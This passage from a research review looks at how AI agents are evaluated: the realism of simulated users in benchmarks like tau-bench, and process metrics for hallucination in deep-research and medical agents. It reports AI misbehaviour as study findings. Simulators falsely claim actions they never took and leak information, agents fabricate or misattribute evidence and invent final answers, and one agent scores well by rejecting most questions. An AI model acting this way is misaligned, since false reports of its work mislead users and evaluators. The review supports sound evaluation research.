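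In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with real people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to role-play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and then rate the agent in a survey. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come from the user.

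Their User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style:** the length, politeness and variety of the user's messages.
- **Information pattern:** how much the user reveals per message, and how early.
- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and objections such as "are you sure?"
- **Error reaction:** frustration, accusations and changes of strategy.
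- **Outcome calibration:** how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people.
- **Evaluation:** how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's ratings.

The first four scores come from counting words and patterns. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*), which is 100 when the values are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

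For outcome calibration, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/N) × |*s_b* − *h_b*|,

where N is the number of tasks, *n_b* is the number in group *b*, and *s_b* and *h_b* are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The table gives the results for six of the simulators, and its first row compares the groups of participants with one another.

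| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcome | Evaluation | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
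| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was still almost 17 points below the human figure. The typical simulator was too cooperative. It gave names and order numbers unprompted, while people gave them only when asked, and it rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. In one airline task, the human customer told the agent bluntly and repeatedly that it had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a reservation for a different trip. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

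The evidence on objections is weaker than the evidence on style. Zhou and colleagues counted signs of frustration or a change of plan across all of a user's messages, without checking whether they immediately followed an error, and they chose their examples to illustrate the pattern. A simulator that complained as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, would still score high. The average also gives politeness as much weight as reactions to error, which matter more in a test of factuality. On error reaction alone, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 score within six points of people.

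### How much the choice of simulator matters

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Developers often announce smaller differences between models as progress.

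They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On moderately hard tasks, where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The method partly explains the first result, because the agent's success rate with people couldn't be lower than 0%, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The simulation's overestimate on moderately hard tasks is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

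The simulated user also matched some groups of speakers better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White US participants who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated user would miss these differences.

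Simulated and real users also led to different failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40.0% with simulated users. Real users misunderstood the agent or followed their instructions only partly, and a developer who relied on simulations would see too few of these errors.

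*AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools and ask the user for help, reports a more favourable result. A GPT-5.5 agent's main score stayed between 39.2 and 44.5 with three user simulators, and reviewers who read 312 simulated replies found only four incorrect. But all three simulators came from OpenAI, and checking whether a reply is reasonable doesn't show whether a real user would have volunteered more, asked something else or given up.

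### Simulators that break their own instructions

A simulator can also fail by not following its instructions, which can be checked without comparing it with people. Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured this in *UserProxyBench* on 375 telecoms, airline, retail and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. Seven models took turns as the user, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 5.7 criteria per task from the user's private instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them.

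Their User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion. This rule is strict enough that a simulator that independently met each criterion 97% of the time would score only about 84%. That is close to the best results in the study, 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.5% for Gemma-31B. GPT-5.4 mini scored lowest, at 59.9%.

The agent's average success rate varied from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user violated its instructions. The most common violation was leaking information before the agent asked for it. For example, one simulator opened a telecoms conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Leaks lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, so they were hard to detect from the score. But the agent did less work in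 successful conversations with a leak, making about one fewer tool call.

Other simulators described events that hadn't happened. Gemma-26B generated a message to the agent saying that it was turning off Airplane Mode on its phone, but it never did, so the phone stayed in that mode. In 134 cases, simulators abandoned the goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting an outcome that the instructions ruled out. These violations were less frequent than leaks (480 cases) but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

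The fidelity score has its own weaknesses. One model both wrote and graded the criteria, and a single author checked ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgments by hand. A check of the telecoms tool logs, which didn't need a judge, found that the simulator had missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. The judge had still passed it on every criterion in 23 of these. Jain and Sandhu also stress that they measure obedience to instructions, not resemblance to people. A simulator with a perfect score could still be more patient and articulate than real customers.

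### Models trained to imitate users

Assistants make unconvincing users, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful, clear and complete. An alternative is to train a model on what users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did this by reversing the roles in human conversations, so that the model learned to produce the user's messages. It used 384,000 conversations, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulated environments by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). The resulting models were more varied than GPT-4o prompted to act as a user, and better at simulating users on automated measures.

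Specialised user simulators did less well in the comparison with people on τ-bench. UserLM-8B, one such model, had a USI of 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it included nearly twice as many identifiers in each message as people did. Three other specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such models struggle to follow complex role-play instructions.

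Training seems more promising when the human conversations come from the same kind of task. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions with the help of a chatbot. A simulator without training could not reproduce their mistakes and greatly overestimated how often they would reach the right answer. After training on conversations from 237 of the questions, it came closer to the human results on 159 new questions.

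A stronger assistant isn't reliably a better user simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the index rises with general ability within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much per conversation as Gemma-31B and followed its instructions less often (77.8% against 84.5%). However, Claude ran without extended reasoning because of a software limitation.

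Simulators can still be useful for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) contains 909 conversations between people and models on mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators received a profile of a user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order. This supports rough comparisons, but simulators could easily rank two assistants of similar quality in the opposite order from people.

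### What this means for factuality

The τ-bench studies measured task success, not whether the agent's statements were true. The following effects on a factuality test are therefore inferences from how the conversations work:

- A user who never objects gives the target model no occasion to correct itself. An early error then stays in the conversation, and propagation may look more common than it would be with real users.
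- A user who supplies the right fact hides ignorance. If the simulator mentions Michio Sugeno while asking who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, the target model only has to agree.
- A user who explains everything at the start removes the gaps that a model might otherwise fill with a guess.
- A user who invents an event gives the target model a false premise, and a judge may blame the target model for repeating it.
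- A user who stops early cuts off the turns in which an error could spread.

Some of these would raise the measured hallucination rate and others would lower it, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

A medical experiment comes closer to a direct test. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups of participants each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. When GPT-4o took the place of the human user, the figure was 60.7%.

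The simulated results also failed to show where people would have trouble. When the task was to name conditions, a scenario's score with simulated patients was unrelated to its score with people. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none. These scores measure the user's final answer, not the truth of the model's claims, but the models themselves mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations with people. Of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information from the user. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

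*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how often simulated and real users object to an assistant's claims. From WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Huang selected replies in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. Huang used language models to label each message as pushback or not and, separately, to judge whether the assistant's position was correct. The table shows how often real users and a simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back when they replied.

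| Assistant's reply | Judged correct? | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Yes | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | No | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user | Yes | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | No | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while the simulator, GPT-6 Luna, focused on whether the assistant was right, even when that meant arguing against its assigned position. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant endorsed the point about the outside observer. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator explained why it failed. In a factuality test, such a simulator would catch many of the target model's errors and give it chances to recover that few real users provide. This concern applies to any test with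 a simulated user, including HalluHard.

This seems to contradict the finding that simulators rarely object. The results may differ because the user needs different knowledge to object in each case. A customer's complaint about a reservation depends on details in the prompt, while the simulator can check a claim about black holes against its own training. The studies also measured objections differently. Huang had not planned the split by correctness in advance, no person labelled the messages, and two models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. Other simulators also behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement about as much as real users did, though they pushed back far more often overall.

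### Validating a simulator

How closely a simulated user must resemble real users depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. An examiner such as the one in CEDI can find errors without behaving like a real user. But to claim how often users will receive false information, researchers need evidence that the simulated users ask questions, reveal information and object roughly as real users do.

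Checking for leaks is the easiest place to start. Designers can keep the reference answer out of the simulator's prompt, then search its messages for facts it stated before the target model did. They can also compare the actions the simulator reports with the tool log. They should ask the simulator the test's questions directly, because it may know the answers from training. Telling it to forget them is not enough. When Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown, the effect of correctness on its objections fell from 41 to 31 percentage points, still far above the effect for real users.

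Prompting a simulator to sound more human can make it match human users less closely. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulators Indian or Kenyan names and locations, which reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. A designer therefore has to test each new prompt against human conversations, and should use different conversations from those used to write the prompt.

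The next step is to run the test with several simulators, preferably from different developers, and report whether the ranking of target models changes. Each simulator's model, prompt and settings should stay the same for all target models, as in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Some evidence suggests that this helps predict results with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on conversations with simulators and then tested them with people. Testing the assistants with simulators not used in their training reproduced the gap seen in the human study. However, simulators may share the same faults. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones, using 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, and found that simulated users are generally poor at reproducing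 the communication problems that real users introduce.

A claim about real users therefore still needs a human subsample. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For factuality, the comparison between simulated and human users should cover how often users object after true and false claims, how much information they volunteer, and the hallucination rate itself. The subsample can't be very small. If 30 of 100 human conversations contain a hallucination, the 95% confidence interval is about nine points either way, which is as large as the difference Seshadri and colleagues found between simulators. Halving that margin would take about 400 conversations.

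## How can the steps before an answer be scored?

A trajectory may contain hundreds of claims and decisions, which a process measure has to reduce to a few numbers. The evaluator divides the record into units small enough to check, decides what evidence each unit needs, and counts the failures. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep research agents, with a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. These agents answer a question by planning, searching the web and summarising what they find, usually many times, before writing a report with citations.

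### Four kinds of failure

The evaluator splits each plan into actions and each summary, including the final report, into atomic claims. It also splits the user's request into sub-queries, the separate conditions that an answer must meet. Suppose a user asks for full-time research jobs in Seattle. The agent can fail in four ways:

- A grounding hallucination is a claim that its evidence does not support. The agent may fabricate a vacancy that appears in none of the retrieved documents, or misattribute a real one by citing the wrong page.
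- A noise-induced hallucination is the neglect of relevant evidence. The agent retrieves a page with a suitable vacancy, but makes no use of it and relies on less relevant pages.
- An intent hallucination is a departure from the request. The agent may ignore the words "full-time", or start searching for something the user didn't ask about.
- A propagation hallucination is an action based on an earlier hallucination. After inventing a vacancy, the agent searches for its application deadline.

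Only the grounding category matches the usual meaning of hallucination. An agent that overlooks a page or forgets a condition has made a mistake, but it may not have made an unsupported claim.

### Counting claims and actions

The evaluator first checks a claim in the final report against only the documents that the report cites for it, but checks a claim made in an earlier step against everything the agent has retrieved. It selects up to five relevant passages of 15 sentences each. A small model trained to tell whether one text implies another classifies the clear cases, and a larger language model handles the rest.

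If the cited documents don't support a claim, the evaluator searches the other retrieved documents. It labels the claim misattributed if they support it and fabricated if they don't. A "fabricated" claim can still be true, for example if the agent recalls an obscure fact from training. Agents also write down reflections along the way, such as "the bibliography may help identify the poet", so the evaluator accepts unsupported intermediate claims if they follow from claims it has already verified, are reasonable next steps, or are common knowledge.

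For each action, a language model takes as input the request, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier claims. It outputs whether the action serves the request and which earlier claim, if any, the action builds on. To find neglected conditions, the evaluator ranks the sub-queries by their relevance to each action and keeps those above the point where relevance drops sharply. A sub-query that no action covers counts as neglected.

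Suppose an agent makes 40 claims, of which 4 are fabricated and 2 misattributed. It takes 20 actions, of which 1 departs from the request and 2 build on earlier hallucinations. It also ignores 1 of the request's 5 sub-queries. Its scores, where 0 is best, are:

- Grounding = (fabricated + misattributed claims)/all claims = (4 + 2)/40 = 0.15.
- Intent = deviating actions/all actions + neglected sub-queries/all sub-queries = 1/20 + 1/5 = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.
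- Propagation = actions built on hallucinations/all actions = 2/20 = 0.10.

The propagation score covers only actions, so if an agent invents a museum's opening year and then calculates the museum's age from it, the wrong age raises the grounding score but not the propagation score.

### Measuring neglected evidence

To measure neglect, the evaluator groups retrieved passages with similar content into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the sub-queries. Rank 1 is the most relevant. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim that the agent made. Each ignored cluster *c* adds a penalty of

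*P_c* = *S_c* × *N_c*/*R_c*,

where *S_c* is the number of passages in the cluster, *R_c* is its rank, and *N_c* is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. The penalty is therefore largest when an agent skips a large, highly relevant cluster and uses many less relevant ones.

For example, an agent retrieves five clusters that contain 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 passages in order of rank. It ignores the cluster at rank 2 and uses the other four. Three of those four rank lower, so the penalty is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. The evaluator adds up the penalties of all ignored clusters and divides the sum by an approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the same number of clusters but skips the most relevant ones:

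*P*_worst ≈ *N*_in × Σ (*S_c*/*R_c*).

Here *N*_in is the number of clusters the agent used, and the sum runs over the highest ranks, one for each ignored cluster. With one ignored cluster, the worst case is 4 × 4/1 = 16, and the final score is 4.5/16 = 0.28. Ignoring only the least relevant cluster would give 0, and ignoring only the most relevant one would give 1.

Zhan and colleagues approximate the worst case because a typical trajectory has far too many combinations of ignored clusters to check. As a result, the score can exceed 1. If the top cluster in the example had one passage instead of four, the worst case would be 4 and the score would be 4.5/4, or about 1.13. They argue that the approximation is safe because about 75% of clusters contain only one to three passages.

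The score also measures how the agent prioritizes evidence, not how much it uses. An agent that uses only the top cluster and ignores the other four scores 0 because it skipped nothing more relevant than what it used, so a low score doesn't rule out a very thin report.

### Results for six research agents

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and Salesforce's open-source agent on 100 questions they selected for difficulty. Grok's website doesn't show the agent's plans, so three of its scores are missing. The table gives the neglected-evidence score on its own scale and the other measures as percentages of claims, actions or sub-queries.

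| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence | Deviating actions | Neglected sub-queries | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
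| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No system is best on every measure. OpenAI's agent covers the user's conditions most thoroughly but fabricates more claims than any other system except Grok. Salesforce's agent neglects the least evidence, plausibly because it retrieves less, but it misattributes the most claims and misses the most conditions.

Fabricated and misattributed claims together total between 22% and 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, so a single grounding score would hide how they differ in the mix of the two. The mix matters because an editor can fix a misattributed claim by changing the citation, but has to find new evidence for a fabricated claim or delete it.

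Zhan and colleagues average the four main scores only to select difficult questions. They don't use the average to compare systems because the scores measure different kinds of things. In the worked example, one more propagated action raises the propagation score by 0.05, and two more fabricated claims raise the grounding score by the same amount, but there is no reason to think these errors do equal harm. Averaging would also rank Qwen first among the five systems with complete results, with 0.151 to OpenAI's 0.155 (lower is better), although Qwen is best on none of the six measures and has the highest propagation rate. Adding the two parts of the intent score raises a similar problem, since one is a share of actions and the other a share of sub-queries.

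### How early errors spread

Propagation looks rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of actions. But Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", based on a separate analysis that also includes claims derived from other claims. They linked two errors if the earlier one implied the later one, or if the later one was an action based on the earlier claim, and then traced each chain back to its first error. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their intermediate work for this analysis.

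In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started chains occurred in the first third of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that early unsupported claims make later steps more vulnerable. But early errors would start most chains even if they were no more likely to spread than others, because more steps follow them. If errors were spread evenly over a trajectory and each link joined two at random, both would fall in the last two thirds with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The earlier one would therefore fall in the first third 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. The observed figure is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that early errors spread more easily. It is still a good reason to check early claims, since they can affect more of the work. Salesforce had fewer chains that started early and made more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

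The agents also relied heavily on what they found first, using far fewer passages from later searches. Their neglect scores tended to rise even when the retrieved documents became more relevant. In a test on 20 questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside Salesforce's agent barely changed this pattern. This suggests the agent's workflow matters as well as the model, though the test covered only one agent.

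Zhan and colleagues report a second bias, a preference for repeated information, which may come partly from the scoring rule. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, the agents ignored 83.6% of small clusters and 74.4% of large ones. One supporting passage is enough for a cluster to count as used, so a large cluster has more chances to count. If an agent had an independent 83.6% chance of ignoring each passage, it would ignore 0.836², or about 70%, of clusters with two passages. The difference could therefore appear without any preference for repetition.

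### Rejecting questions that have no answer

Half of the 100 questions call for a short answer, and 25 of these have no answer. Zhan and colleagues created those 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question. One asks for a footballer who was the first from his birth country to play in the English Premier League. They changed his zodiac sign from Taurus to Scorpio, so no player fits the description. The correct response is to report that there is no answer.

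The table shows how the systems handled both kinds of question. The middle column is calculated from each system's overall rejection rate. It is approximate because Zhan and colleagues ran every question twice and counted it as a success if either run succeeded.

| System | Answerable: correct | Answerable: rejected | Unanswerable: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% |
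| Perplexity | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Grok | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions and 80% of the answerable ones, so it showed no ability to tell them apart. Qwen's agent distinguished them somewhat better, although it answered no question correctly. Zhan and colleagues credit only OpenAI and Perplexity with distinguishing the two kinds of question. The calculated figures suggest otherwise for Perplexity, which rejected answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones.

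Overall accuracy would be misleading here. Salesforce has the highest, at 40%, but it answered none of the answerable questions correctly. A program that rejected every question would score 50%.

### Following a claim through a medical consultation

DeepHalluBench counts an error as propagated when the agent later acts on it. In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead track unsupported claims from one turn of a medical conversation to the next. They took 90 cases from text, image and agent tasks and made eight versions of each, for a total of 720 scenarios. One version is unchanged, and the other seven cover every combination of one or more of three disruptions: omitting key evidence such as laboratory results, inserting a contradictory statement, and delivering evidence late.

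A judge model reads each transcript together with a reference answer and a list of what the researchers withheld, inserted or delayed. At every turn, it extracts the tested model's factual claims and marks those that the information released so far doesn't support. For example, a claim that a patient has a fever is unsupported if her temperature isn't released until the next turn, even if the claim turns out to be right.

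The researchers fix the user's messages before the conversation begins. This makes it a scripted dialogue rather than an interactive evaluation in Xuan and colleagues' sense, but it still allows process measures.

The judge's counts produce eight ratios. The examples in the table come from an invented case of a woman with stomach pain whose medical history has no information about medicines or blood tests.

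| Ratio | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical fabrication | Invented numbers/all numbers stated | The model gives a haemoglobin level without a blood test |
| Unsubstantiated facts | Unsupported factual claims/all factual claims | It states that she takes aspirin |
| Persistence | Unsupported claims that reappear later/all unsupported claims introduced | It mentions the aspirin again |
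| Cross-contamination | Uses of an unsupported claim as a premise/opportunities for such use | It reasons that aspirin makes an ulcer likely |
| Dependency | Unsupported items in the final evidence/all items in the final evidence | It lists aspirin as a reason for the diagnosis |
| Critical omission | Omissions of critical evidence/opportunities to include it | It leaves out a normal endoscopy |
| Suppression | Unsupported claims corrected or questioned after a contradiction/unsupported claims exposed by contradictions | Told that she takes no medicines, it withdraws the claim |
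| New generation | New hallucinations caused by contradictions/all contradictions | It replies that she must have stopped last week |

Higher scores are better only for suppression. If a failure cannot occur in a case, Ding and colleagues exclude that case from the metric's average instead of counting it as a success. For example, they exclude cases without contradictions from the average contradiction ratio.

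Persistence needs to be read alongside the number of unsupported claims. A model that makes ten such claims and repeats two has a persistence of 0.2, while a model that makes one and repeats it has a persistence of 1. The second model has a worse ratio but has introduced less false or unsupported information.

### What changes when evidence is missing or late

Ding and colleagues tested three models on each of three types of task. The combination of missing and delayed evidence was the most disruptive. Compared with the undisturbed cases, it increased persistence by 10 to 28 percentage points in all nine sets of results, while the share of unsupported factual claims rose by at most 7 points. The disruption therefore mainly led the models to repeat more of the unsupported claims they had already made.

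On image cases, for example, GPT-5.5's rate of unsupported facts rose from 5% to 12% and its persistence rose from 5% to 33%, but the share of unsupported items in its final evidence rose only from 3% to 7%. That share changed by at most 4 points in all nine sets of results. An evaluator who examined only the evidence for the final diagnosis would have missed most of the change.

The increase in persistence could also be due to conversation length. A conversation with delayed evidence may have more turns, which gives an unsupported claim more chances to reappear, and the ratio doesn't correct for this. The use of unsupported claims as premises also increased less consistently than their repetition, rising in seven sets of results but falling for Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 on agent tasks.

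Adding a contradiction to a case with missing and delayed evidence sometimes helped, lowering persistence in seven of the nine sets of results. A model may reconsider its assumptions when it sees an obvious conflict, but not when a test result is missing. The suppression ratio is less informative because it seems to depend on very few events. For Claude Opus 4.7 on agent tasks, it fell from 100% in the undisturbed cases to 0% with delayed evidence, though the researchers had inserted no contradiction in either condition.

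Ding and colleagues also checked whether models noticed missing information, asked useful questions, detected contradictions, revised their diagnoses and supported their conclusions. When evidence was missing and delayed, the rate of detecting contradictions in image cases fell from 100% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 29% for GPT-5.5. The share of supported evidence in their conclusions fell by only 6 points for each model.

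Ding and colleagues conclude from such results that early hallucinations become diagnostic errors mainly because models fail to detect contradictions and revise their beliefs. Their text cases don't fit this explanation well. When evidence was missing and delayed, all three models in these cases detected every contradiction and their rates of justified revision stayed at 94% or above, but persistence still rose by 10 or 11 points. Researchers could test the explanation by pointing out the contradictions to the models and checking whether the models then repeat fewer unsupported claims.

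### Combining process and outcome in one score

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take the opposite approach to Zhan and colleagues and combine process and outcome into a single score for each trajectory. They argue that accuracy creates a "high-score illusion", because an agent gets full credit for a right answer even if it wasted most of its searches or invented its evidence. Their score is

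*U* = *A* × *E*^*w* × *C*^*v*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, *E* is efficiency, *C* is what they call cognitive quality, and *w* and *v* are weights. Because the terms are multiplied, a very low value on one pulls down the whole score.

Efficiency compares a small bonus for longer tasks with the cost of the agent's actions:

*E* = (1 + γ ln *T*)/(1 + ln Σ *cₜpₜ*).

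*T* is the number of steps, γ sets the size of the bonus, *cₜ* is the cost of step *t*, and *pₜ* is a penalty. The penalty is 1 for most steps but rises when two consecutive steps add nothing new and return similar results.

Cognitive quality is a weighted average of grounding and robustness, *C* = β*G* + (1 − β)*R*. A model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim in the final answer, and *G* is the geometric mean of these probabilities. With three claims at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary average is 0.60. One unsupported claim can therefore lower *G* sharply, especially in a short answer.

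Robustness depends on how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the testers planted. The formula is *R* = exp(−λ*D*), where *D* is the average number of steps the agent takes to find something useful again, and λ sets how fast the score falls. If λ is 0.5 and the agent needs two steps on average, *R* is 0.37. With β at 0.5, cognitive quality in this example is about 0.28. If efficiency is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, a correct answer scores √(0.8 × 0.28), or about 0.48. A wrong answer scores 0.

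Chen and colleagues' score can therefore separate good and bad routes to a correct answer, but it gives all wrong answers the same score. An agent that searches carefully and makes one honest mistake scores no better than one that invents everything. The grounding term covers only the final answer, so a claim invented along the way lowers it only if the claim appears in that answer.

The definition of a useful step can also miss steps that rule out wrong answers, which are often a large part of good research. It counts a step as useful only if the results are more similar to the correct answer than anything the agent found earlier. An agent that finds proof that a suspect was abroad on the day of a crime has learned something important, even if the page doesn't resemble the culprit's name.

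Chen and colleagues measure how much help an agent needs on tasks it fails unaided. They reveal the beginning of a correct solution and find the smallest share of it that lets the agent reach a target success rate, such as 90%. This share is the minimum hint rate. If an agent needs the first three of ten equal steps, its rate is 0.3. The measure can distinguish an agent that was close to solving a task from one that could not start it, even though both have the same accuracy.

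### Finding the faulty step and giving feedback

A developer can't tell from an overall score which step to fix, so *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to identify the step where an agent's hallucination began. This measures how well a model diagnoses errors, which is a different skill from avoiding them.

The first error in a trajectory isn't always the one that caused the failure. Suppose an agent misreads a date in step 2, notices the mistake in step 4, and invents a source in step 7 that leads to a wrong answer. Correcting the date earlier wouldn't have changed the result. Zhan and colleagues look for the root cause, which they define as the earliest uncorrected error that led to the wrong answer. To find it, a language model reads the trajectory backwards from the final answer and ignores errors that the agent later abandoned. The root cause is harder to identify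 than the first error because the model must judge what would have happened without it.

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents under Process-Level Feedback*, instead give agents feedback on their research process. Feedback can make an evaluation interactive. It also shows whether an agent can fix a fault after being told about it, which can't be learned from a hallucination rate or the location of an error.

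Results with feedback depend on how specific the comments are. A comment like "Check your sources" leaves the agent to find the error, while "the page you cite for the founding date doesn't mention it" identifies the error directly. Extra turns may help even without useful comments, so a fair comparison would give a second group of agents the same number of turns and only a general request to review their work.

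### When the process and the answer disagree

A sound process can end in a wrong answer. In some of the failures that Zhan and colleagues analysed, the evaluator found no hallucination in the steps before the answer. Salesforce's agent tended to report that it had found nothing, while the commercial agents often made up an answer at the end. On an answerable question, plain accuracy counts both responses as failures. But the absence of a detected hallucination doesn't prove that the search was good, because an agent can miss the one page it needs without making a false claim.

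An agent can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang in which models identified the correct diagnosis partway through a case but dropped it when later evidence suggested a more familiar pattern. A test that scored only the final diagnosis would not distinguish these models from models that never found the correct one.

The reverse case, a faulty process with a right answer, is harder to notice because nothing in the result suggests a problem. On CiteVQA, another 2026 benchmark that Ding and colleagues discuss, models answered questions about documents correctly while citing the wrong evidence. They also cite DDX-TRACE, a medical diagnosis benchmark, which showed that models may guess a plausible diagnosis without gathering the essential evidence. Salesforce's results on unanswerable questions are similar in one respect, since its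 agent was right 80% of the time only because it rejected most questions of any kind.

If an agent makes an unsupported claim but then checks and withdraws it, its final answer may still be well supported. DeepHalluBench's grounding score still counts the original claim, so it penalises an agent that corrects itself as much as one that doesn't. Evaluators who care about self-correction therefore need to record whether the agent later corrected each error.

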